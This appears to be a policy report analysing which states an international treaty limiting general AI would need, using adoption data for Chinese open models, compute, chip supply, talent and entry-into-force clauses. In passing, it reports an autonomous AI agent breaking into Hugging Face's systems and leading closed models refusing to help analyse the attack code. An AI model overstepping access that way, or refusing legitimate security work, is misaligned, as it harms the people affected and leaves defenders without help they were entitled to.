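Lambert and Brand exclude these conversions, as well as derivatives with five or fewer downloads. By this count, the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Developers changed their usual base model within about two years, so a ban on Chinese weights would not necessarily keep them on the old models for long.

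Hugging Face's counts of derivative models include only those that people upload and label with the base model, so they leave out any version of Qwen that a company modifies and keeps private. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party point out that a model can also be renamed and built into other products without mentioning its origin. A government therefore could not use Hugging Face's list as an inventory of the Chinese models in its economy.

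### What OpenRouter traffic shows

OpenRouter's figures measure use directly, because the service counts the tokens that each model processes. But people quote very different percentages from it:

- **72.7% of open-model tokens in January 2026.** Lambert and Brand calculated this Chinese share from the ten most used open models each month.
- **30% to 46% of all traffic.** Chinese models had stayed above 30% every week since 8 February 2026, up from an average of 11% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.
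- **About 60% of American companies' tokens in July.** This is the Bloomberg figure that eWeek reports.
- **60% of requests from the United States in August.** The House committees' figure covers all open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. It therefore implies a Chinese share somewhere between 30% and 60%.

OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical. They pay for a service that makes it easy to compare models, so they may care more about price than a company with a long contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the traffic is programming, according to AI Central's *The Undercut*. These biases probably make Chinese models look more popular than they are. But OpenRouter's data leave out models that companies run on their own servers, and the House committees warn that the billing data could "drastically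 understate" the use of Chinese models for this reason.

In the same data, customers change models quickly. Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27%. Switching must be fairly easy for customers who only send requests to a hosted model.

In June 2026 the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 for 18 days under export controls. The suspension is the closest thing to a test of how customers respond when a government withdraws a leading general model but Chinese open weights stay available. AI Central reports that American companies' use of Chinese AI surged during the suspension, and that the Chinese share had not fallen back by early July. The share had been high since February, so the suspension may explain only part of the increase. Still, a tool-only regime that restricts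 domestic models but not foreign weights would likely lead to the same behaviour.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, in April 2026 (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They wrote to DoorDash in July and published their findings about all three companies on 20 November.

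Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that it could adapt open-weight models much more freely than proprietary ones.

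DoorDash has downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, which is the committees' threshold. Those minimums total only $125,000, so it is hard to tell from them how much DoorDash relies on the models. DoorDash and Airbnb both said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use would not show up in those developers' revenue either.

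Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August, and the company has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX also develops the Grok models, so Cursor has a possible replacement within its own group, which most companies that use Chinese weights lack.

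These cases cannot show how common such use is, because the committees chose companies that were already using Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". The investor Martin Casado has estimated that there is an 80% chance that an American start-up pitching with open-weight models uses Chinese ones. Memorandum, a newsletter that reports the estimate, makes clear that it covers only start-ups already using open weights, so it does not mean that 80% of all American start-ups use Chinese AI.

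### Evidence from other regions

The German industrial company Siemens told the Financial Times that it uses DeepSeek and Z.ai models alongside American ones and Mistral's, according to LiFO's *Οι εταιρείες στρέφονται στην Κίνα για φτηνότερη τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. European companies use Chinese models to save money, as American companies do. They also have a political reason, because they saw from the US controls on Anthropic's models that relying on American AI was risky.

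There is much less evidence from poorer countries. Rai reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, but not how many use it. AI Singapore's use of Qwen shows that a public programme can depend on Chinese weights, but not how many Singaporeans use the result. None of the measures above separates out Latin American use. A regime that wanted to recruit governments in these regions would have to survey companies and public agencies there, because American data is a poor guide to use in countries with less money and fewer data centres.

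In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the House committees say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Adoption figures would miss this use, because one attacker adds almost nothing to any count of downloads or tokens. A low adoption rate is therefore no reassurance to members worried mainly about misuse.

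### Which uses a ban would displace

A ban on general models would not affect most downloads, because most are of small models for jobs such as search and tagging. It would affect programming most. Coding agents write software, run it and correct their own mistakes over many steps, so the best come close to Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies that use agents for other work would also lose them. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, runs 1,200 agents on Chinese models and has halved its AI spending, according to AI Central.

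Airbnb's support summaries are a harder case because the system does one narrow job but runs on a language model that someone could turn into an agent. Airbnb could probably keep the system if the rules applied to the finished product, but if they applied to the underlying model and it was capable enough, Airbnb would have to replace the model even though nobody is worried about the summaries. The MIRI draft avoids much of this disruption by letting existing applications keep running, but companies could not count on getting stronger models to replace the ones they use now.

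A ban could also take away tools that security teams need. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but they refused. It finished the work with a compressed version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to The AI Wire. A regime that removed such models from member states would need to give security teams another way to examine malicious code.

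### What switching would cost

DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others. How long a transition takes therefore depends more on how deeply companies have built a model into their products than on how many models they use.

The running costs are easier to estimate. An OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones, according to The Decoder. A company that moved the same number of tokens to an American model would therefore pay 2.5 to 10 times as much. The House committees found that prices differed by a factor of up to 30, but Uren points out that they did not estimate the cost of running open weights privately. Companies can limit the increase by using expensive models sparingly. DoorDash, for example, gives simpler tasks to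 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and uses Fable only for the hardest.

These estimates assume that a company can replace a Chinese general model with an American one, but a tool-only regime would restrict both. For narrow tasks, a company could train a smaller model, and Hugging Face says fine-tuning often quickly narrows the gap between small and leading models. A smaller model would work better for summarising support calls than for writing software. A company that relied on a coding agent might have to hire more programmers or accept slower work, and a comparison of token prices leaves out both.

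### How dependence affects the decision to join

Widespread use gives companies a reason to lobby against a ban. When Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models in the summer of 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said people should use excellent open-source models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). A Bloomberg report quoted in OODA Loop's *China's AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* says heavy use by American companies makes restrictions hard to impose without disrupting those companies.

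A government that worries about depending on China may not be more willing to join a tool-only regime. The House committees want to reduce American reliance on Chinese models partly by funding American open-weight ones, which would also put more general models into circulation. European companies that use Chinese models as insurance against American export controls might object even more strongly to a joint American and Chinese restriction, because it would cut off both suppliers.

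If China stays out of the agreement and keeps publishing open weights, a government that joins must ask its companies to give up cheap models that their foreign competitors can still use. The more those companies rely on the models, the more they lose if their government joins. If China joins and stops its releases, a country that only adapts Chinese weights gains much less by staying out. Interest in an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so many of that country's companies would soon want a replacement from Mistral or a Korean developer. That would make the French and South Korean governments more important to recruit.

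## Calculating how much compute, chip supply and talent the regime must cover

How much a regime needs France or South Korea to join depends partly on what developers there could train with the chips they can get. The regime's designers can work this out for any outside state by first choosing the scale of training to forbid. They then estimate how many chips the largest project there could use and calculate how long those chips would take to reach that scale.

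### Chips for a forbidden training run

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If it runs at 40% of that speed for 180 days, it performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 FLOP, or about 6 × 10²¹. Dividing the amount of compute the regime forbids by that figure gives the number of H100s needed to reach it in 180 days.

The first three scales in the table are the MIRI draft's limit, the threshold in China's export-control draft and Aguirre's cap. The fourth is Belfield's (2024) forecast, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that the largest training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

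| Training scale today | H100s needed for six months | H100s needed for an equally capable model in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 6 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 32 million | 1.2 million |

The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. After three years at that rate, the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 27.

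All these figures are rough. For their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of full speed. An H100 could then do about two and a half times as much work, so the 10²⁶ run would need about 6,400 chips and the 10²⁴ run about 64.

### How long outside projects would take

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. The next table gives the H100-equivalents of hardware that would be outside the regime if China, France and South Korea did not join.

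The DeepSeek figure comes from the minutes of an investor meeting, which Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Horinger is a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity partly from satellite images. The last row is ChinaTalk's rough estimate of the chips China needs for training.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
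|---|---|---|---|
| One Korean team's 1,000 B200s | 2,500 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| DeepSeek | 20,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 35,000 | 3 months | 2.3 years |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| China's dedicated training chips | 128,000 | 3 weeks | 7 months |

Every project in the table could exceed the MIRI limit within two weeks. With a limit that low, the regime would need to include France, South Korea and any other state where one developer can get a few hundred chips. Only Horinger and China's dedicated training chips could reach Aguirre's cap within about a year. Horinger would probably take longer than the table suggests, because Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's.

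If general AI were dangerous only at the scale Belfield projected for 2030, coverage would be much easier. China would need nearly six years to complete a training run of that size, even using all the compute available to it, which ChinaTalk puts at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But few members would want to wait until models reached that scale before restricting anything, since the models that worry governments today took far less compute.

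Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Mistral's chips would take about that long to reach Aguirre's cap.

### How algorithmic progress erodes coverage

A project with few chips can finish sooner by waiting for better training methods. The Korean team in the table would need 3.2 years to finish a 10²⁶ run started today. If methods improved threefold a year, the team could wait 14 months, train for 11, and have an equally capable model after about two years.

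Suppose a run would take D years with today's methods, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year. If D is greater than 1 / ln g, which is about 11 months when g is 3, the project will finish sooner by waiting for better methods before it starts. The earliest possible finish is then (1 + ln(D ln g)) / ln g years away. A shorter run finishes earliest if it starts immediately.

Members can use the same formula to decide how many chips to tolerate in any one outside project. The table gives the largest number that would still delay a model equivalent to today's 10²⁶ run for the chosen time. For Aguirre's cap, each number would be ten times as large.

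| Delay wanted | Chips allowed if methods stop improving | Chips allowed if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| 3 years | 2,600 | 880 |
| 5 years | 1,600 | 100 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI total of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which 880 chips are about 0.004%. A treaty that covered 99% of the total would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents outside, enough for 12 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

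A fixed limit on the uncovered share also gets weaker every year. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the outside stock grew at that pace, the uncovered 1% would amount to about three million chips after three years. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, those chips could support more than 5,000 equivalent runs instead of 12. To keep the number at 12, members would have to divide the uncovered share by about 7.5 every year, bringing it to roughly 0.002% after three years.

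Members could stop the outside stock from growing by refusing to sell chips to states that stay out. Stopping improvements in methods would be harder. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. That is plausible if most researchers and chips are inside the regime and research outside slows. If the yearly improvement fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, the Korean team would need about three years instead of two.

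### Where the chips are and who uses them

National shares depend on whether researchers count the chips in a country, those its companies own or those its developers can use.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| New AI compute since 2022, by final location | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of known chip clusters in May 2025, by location | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership | 71%, held by five companies | About 11% |
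| Compute that developers can use, including chips rented abroad | No estimate | About 14% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and includes chips that China makes itself. It leaves about 18% for all other states combined. The second row comes from an earlier Epoch dataset. In the third row, the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI, and the Chinese figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures Epoch's ownership data by electrical power instead of computing speed. The last row is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million divided by Epoch's 20 million.

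The United States' share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data. A regime that included the United States would therefore have covered a larger share of compute over that period without adding members, even if the number of chips outside it also grew.

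Data on who owns AI chips may not show who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have very little compute. It also leaves out smuggled chips and does not track where a company keeps its hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a system's location doesn't establish who uses it either, because customers can use many of these systems remotely.

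ChinaTalk estimated that the compute available to Chinese developers consisted of about 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling, 900,000 from Chinese manufacturers and just over a million rented abroad. More than a third of this compute may therefore be outside China, much of it in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle built with ByteDance.

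Malaysia therefore matters to a regime, although it has no leading AI developer. If China stayed out but Malaysia joined, inspectors there could stop Chinese laboratories from training forbidden models on the Johor chips. A training run can take place entirely inside one foreign data centre, so the delay in sending data over long distances is not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use foreign chips for large runs. Chinese rules on exporting user data are a more likely obstacle.

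Rented compute is also growing. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's foreign cloud capacity to rise from one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The institute puts China's total at 4.6 million now and 8.8 million in 2027. ChinaTalk estimated the current total at 1.8 to 4.8 million.

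ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million chips by estimating demand, but this is weak confirmation because the result depends on an assumed utilization rate. The estimate divides the about 558,000 chips China needs for its present workloads by 20%, the share of the stock assumed to be in use at any moment. A 10% share would give 5.6 million chips, and a 30% share would give 1.9 million.

H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of how many people could run a finished model. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with American export rules. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but according to ChinaTalk, an H20 may be better than an H100 at running models because of its high memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Members who want to limit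 outside use of general agents should therefore measure that capacity separately.

### Does China have 5% of American compute?

Cheung and Wang attributed this claim to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhang gives a different account of what may be the same remarks. In the minutes he describes, DeepSeek says it achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power. This figure compares one company with its competitors, and someone repeating it may have turned it into a national figure. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and in a report carried by Fortune (2026), Bloomberg said it had not verified a transcript circulating online.

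The 5% figure underestimates China's total compute. Epoch's figures for new compute since 2022 imply that China has about 14% as much as the United States, and its cluster data imply 20%. If the United States has 72% of Epoch's 20 million, the 2.8 million that Chinese developers can use are about 19% of the US total.

The claim is more accurate for training compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which would give China about 6%. Both ratios can be right, because Epoch AI finds that leading laboratories probably don't use most of the world's AI compute. The rest runs advertising systems, search engines and other products.

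For a tool-only regime, the total matters more, because a government that wanted to overtake the members could order companies to move chips from those products to training. Even 5% would be enough for many forbidden runs, since 5% of 14.4 million American H100-equivalents is 720,000, or 45 times what a 10²⁶ run needs.

### The chip supply chain and China's substitutes

Existing chips are spread over many data centres, but only a few companies can make new ones. Belfield counted one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control.

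| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | NVIDIA, with over 60% of the world's AI compute; Google and Amazon | Huawei, whose best current chip has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100 |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip | SMIC, which fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| Advanced lithography (printing the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light) | ASML in the Netherlands | Probably none until after 2030; SMIC uses older machines |
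| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the United States | CXMT and XMC, with enough for about 240,000 Huawei chips in 2026 |

The market share and TSMC's position come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. MIRI identifies the lithography and memory suppliers, and Epoch AI assesses the Chinese substitutes.

Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. NVIDIA should ship 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of NVIDIA's. Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's production. About half a million of its chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or that was smuggled in, and Epoch assumes the stockpile will run out this year. Another 750,000 probably use ordinary Chinese memory, which is slower.

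Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028 would raise this to about 11%. By then the weakness of each chip would matter more than the shortage of memory. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so Huawei must make up for weaker chips by connecting more silicon in each package and more chips in each system.

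Comparing Huawei with NVIDIA understates the Chinese capability that a regime must account for. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would support 55 six-month training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP each. The 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support about seven. Even if weak software halved these numbers, an embargo could not stop China from training at 10²⁶ FLOP. It could keep China well behind the largest American data centres, but that helps only if the regime's members forbid nothing below the scale of those data centres.

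There is some evidence that Chinese companies can already train large models without NVIDIA chips. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. A change in American export policy could still affect China's computing power more than Huawei's factories do. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million NVIDIA H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

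### Counting researchers

People who can advance frontier AI are much harder to count than chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reproduces an Economist ranking of countries based on papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. China and the United States come first. The ranking counts researchers by the country where they work, so someone who studied in Beijing and works in California counts toward the American total, but would count toward the Chinese total if they returned to work in China.

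Where researchers work matters most in the short term, because they may have access to chips there. Education matters too, because a country that educates many researchers can rebuild its workforce even if some leave. Citizenship determines who is subject to a member's laws while abroad. Counts based on conference papers omit many of the relevant people, because companies keep much of their best work secret.

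A percentage target has the same weakness for researchers as for chips. If 10,000 people had the necessary skills, a number within Scher and colleagues' range, a regime that covered 99% of them would leave out 100, enough to fill three teams the size of Motif's.

Those teams would still need hardware. According to the minutes, Liang Wenfeng told investors that differences in computing power explain the differences in talent between China and the United States. He had a financial reason to stress hardware, but Motif's difficulties after it left the Korean programme support his claim.

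MIRI proposes monitoring researchers through interviews and auditors placed in selected organisations. It also proposes funding former AI developers to move into safer research, so that outside states would have to offer more to recruit them. These measures might keep important people from leaving, but they would not let members verify each country's share of AI talent. A rule based on that share would also push governments to restrict emigration, which many democracies would refuse to do.

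### Which measure to use

| Measure | Concentration | Ease of checking | Speed of change | Indispensable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High, but far more than enough for forbidden runs lies outside the United States | Fair for large sites, poor for small ones | Months | The United States and China; at low limits, also France, South Korea and hosts such as Malaysia |
| Chip supply | Very high, with one to three companies at many steps | Good | Years | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and China |
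| Talent | Uncertain, with China and the United States in front | Poor | Months | The United States and China; potentially any state with enough chips |

Chip supply is easier to control than compute or talent. Inspectors would have to watch only a small number of factories, and even outsiders can trace much of the output. 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that Epoch could estimate national shares of AI compute from customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan. A competitor would need years to replace TSMC or ASML.

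Existing compute is harder to verify. Amanda Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch's list of more than 60 very large sites covers only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The difference between those figures is 80 times the number of chips needed for a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. Epoch reached this range by separately estimating how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many chips dealers resold in China. Trade records are also inconsistent, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

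Supply controls do not affect chips that outsiders already have, which can keep working for years. A regime therefore needs the supplier states to limit new chips, and it needs a separate ceiling on the chips available to any outside project. Members should set that ceiling as a number of H100-equivalents, not as a share of the world's total, and lower it as methods improve. Writing either condition into a treaty raises problems, including that most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state.

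The regime must include China under all three measures, at any limit now under discussion. Without China, the other supplier states could keep French developers from expanding much beyond their present hardware, but Huawei could make enough chips in a year for several training runs at Aguirre's cap. South Korea matters because it supplies memory and has independent developers. If South Korea, China, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands all joined, the strongest known independent developer left outside would be Mistral, which has enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three months.

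## Writing the clause that says which states must join

A treaty normally does not bind governments as soon as they sign it. Each government must then ratify it, confirming under its own law that it accepts the obligations. An entry-into-force clause says how many states, or which ones, must ratify before those obligations begin. Economists call it a minimum participation clause when it is meant to protect early members from acting without enough others. In a tool-only regime, this clause would determine whether American developers might have to stop training general models before China had joined, and whether a supplier such as South Korea could delay the treaty for everyone else.

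Until the treaty takes effect, governments that have signed or ratified it are required only to avoid defeating its object and purpose, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A government could argue that one more large training run does not do that, so compute limits would have little force until enough states had ratified.

### Six treaties and their conditions

Negotiators have used simple counts of states, named states plus a count, closed lists, and shares of the regulated activity. The times in the table run from the day each treaty opened for signature.

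| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time to enter into force | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 4 years 3 months | Nobody |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1 year 8 months | Each of the three named states |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 listed states | Not in force after 30 years | Each of the 44 |
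| Montreal Protocol | 11 states or blocs with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 1 year 3 months | Any state or bloc with more than a third of consumption |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 6 years 11 months | Nobody at first, then Russia |
| Ballast Water Management Convention | 30 states with 35% of merchant shipping tonnage | 13 years 3 months | Nobody |

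The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature, according to the clause reproduced in the US Department of State's *Article XXI*. Hungary became the 65th state in late 1996, which fixed the start date, and 22 more states ratified before it arrived. One was the United States, whose Senate approved the convention only five days before it took effect. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, ratified about six months afterwards. The fixed date probably put useful pressure on hesitant governments, but the clause did not guarantee that the states with the most chemical weapons would join. The convention now has 193 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*.

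Treaties still commonly require a set number of ratifications without naming the states that must join. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, needed 60 and passed that number in September 2025, according to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold, to enter into force in* (2025). AZERTAC also reports that the UN cybercrime treaty needs 40. A shared procedure for exchanging electronic evidence is useful to whichever 40 states adopt it, but a cap on general AI would achieve much less if the 40 did not include the states where developers train it.

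The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, could not take effect until certain named states joined. Those states already supported it, so naming them caused little delay. China and France also had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992. If the negotiators had named them too, the treaty might have taken effect 22 years later than it did. It grew to 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing, as Scher and colleagues note.

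The test-ban treaty lists the 44 states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a clause that would include India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected that its ratification had been made a condition without its consent, and it has never signed. The United States and China signed but did not ratify. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left the treaty nine ratifications short of the 44.

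A long list of required states can keep a treaty from taking effect even when each state is likely to ratify. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that they all did would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. For a list of five, it would be 77%. Although the test ban treaty is not in force, its preparatory organisation has built most of its planned monitoring stations. An AI regime could also train inspectors and test equipment before its treaty took effect, but nobody would have to obey its limits until then.

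The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect on the earliest date its entry-into-force clause allowed. The United States and the European Community together accounted for well over a third of consumption of these chemicals, so the treaty could not take effect unless at least one of them joined. Its restrictions on trade with non-members also gave states a reason to join.

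Under the Kyoto Protocol, which capped industrialised countries' greenhouse-gas emissions, the United States had 36.1% of the emissions that counted and Russia had 17.4%. Neither could block the protocol alone. But when the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the remaining states had 63.9%, or 46.5% without Russia. The refusal therefore gave Russia a veto that the protocol did not explicitly grant. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

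The ballast water convention, which aims to stop ships from spreading invasive species, had the 30 states it needed several years before it had the required 35% of world shipping tonnage. In late 2015 new ratifications brought the total so close to 35% that the International Maritime Organization had to recalculate the size of the world's fleet, and it found that the total was just too low. Because the clause used current tonnage, growth in other states' fleets could raise the amount required. The clause also counted ships by flag, although many owners register their ships in countries such as Panama where they do little other business. A clause based on the location of AI chips would have the same weakness, since Chinese developers rent many of their chips abroad.

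These times do not show how much each clause mattered, because the treaties also differed in other ways. For example, equipment for treating ballast water was expensive and unproven, while chemical companies were already developing substitutes for the gases that the Montreal Protocol restricted.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

Before writing *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of how many states a treaty can keep as members. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) Barrett looked for agreements that would last without one. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

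Suppose that each of ten states loses 3 by restraining itself, and that each state's restraint gives all ten a benefit of 1. A state that restrains itself loses 3 and gains only 1 from doing so, so it is 2 better off if it doesn't, whatever the others do. No state restrains itself, although each would gain 7 if all ten did. More generally, when n states restrain themselves, each of them gets n − 3 and each of the others gets n.

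The agreement could add a clause under which no state has to act until four have joined. With four members, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If one left, the agreement would lapse and that state would get nothing, so all four stay. Each of the six outsiders gets 4 without acting. An outsider that joined would raise the benefit to 5 but lose 3 by acting, leaving it with 2, so it stays out. The ten states together gain 28, compared with 70 if they all acted.

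Every state would rather be one of the six that stay out than one of the four that join. Each therefore has a reason to wait for others to ratify first, which may delay the agreement even though four states would gain from it.

A threshold of ten removes the free-riding, because ratifying doesn't bind a state until the other nine have also ratified, and the last state gains 7 by joining. But any one state can block the agreement. Suppose one state cares less about the problem and gains only 0.2 from each state's restraint. With all ten acting, it would gain 2 but lose 3 from its own restraint, so it would refuse. A payment of slightly more than 1 would change its mind, but it could demand much more, because the other nine have 63 to gain between them. A threshold of nine would let them go ahead without it and gain 6 each.

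### Whether members would stop if one left

The threshold of ten works only if each state believes that the other nine would stop as soon as it left. But the nine would each get 9 − 3 = 6 if they carried on and nothing if they stopped, so they would have a strong reason to carry on. The state that left would then get 9 instead of 7, so a state that foresees this will leave.

The same reasoning applies to the remaining nine, and to each smaller group until there are four. If one of the four leaves, the other three get 3 − 3 = 0 whether they act or not, so they lose nothing by stopping and their threat to stop is believable. In general, if restraint costs c and gives each state a benefit of b, the self-enforcing membership is the smallest whole number greater than c/b. With ten states and a benefit of 1, this membership varies with the cost as follows.

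| Cost of restraint | Self-enforcing membership | Total gain from the agreement | Total gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 | 70 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

Barrett similarly concluded that agreements of this kind can keep many members mainly when cooperation would bring little gain. Raising the number of states the clause requires does not change this if everyone expects the members to ignore the requirement.

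The result is less discouraging for a weakest-link aim. Suppose each state gets 10 if all ten act and nothing otherwise. If one leaves, the other nine would each lose 3 by acting and gain nothing, so they would stop. A clause requiring all ten is then believable, and every state that values the outcome at more than 3 has a reason to stay. But even when the aim is to prevent superintelligence anywhere, members might keep acting because they think delaying an outsider is worth the loss.

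Competition also changes the calculation. In the first example, the nine would stop complying only if each lost more than 6 by falling behind the state that left. Washington might well expect to lose that much by falling behind China, and Beijing might expect the same of falling behind the United States. Neither would be likely to resume training forbidden models just because a country with no large data centres had left.

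A believable threat may still fail to deter. A government that expects to win a race will not stay in the regime merely because leaving would start one. Carrying out the threat would also increase the danger that led members to sign.

Most entry-into-force clauses don't create this threat, because they apply only once. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number required for entry into force, unless its text provides otherwise. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found no specific criteria for ending any of them entirely. In the AI agreement he imagines, members cannot shut down one another's chips, and they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Barrett's mechanism would need an extra provision releasing the remaining members if a particular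 state left.

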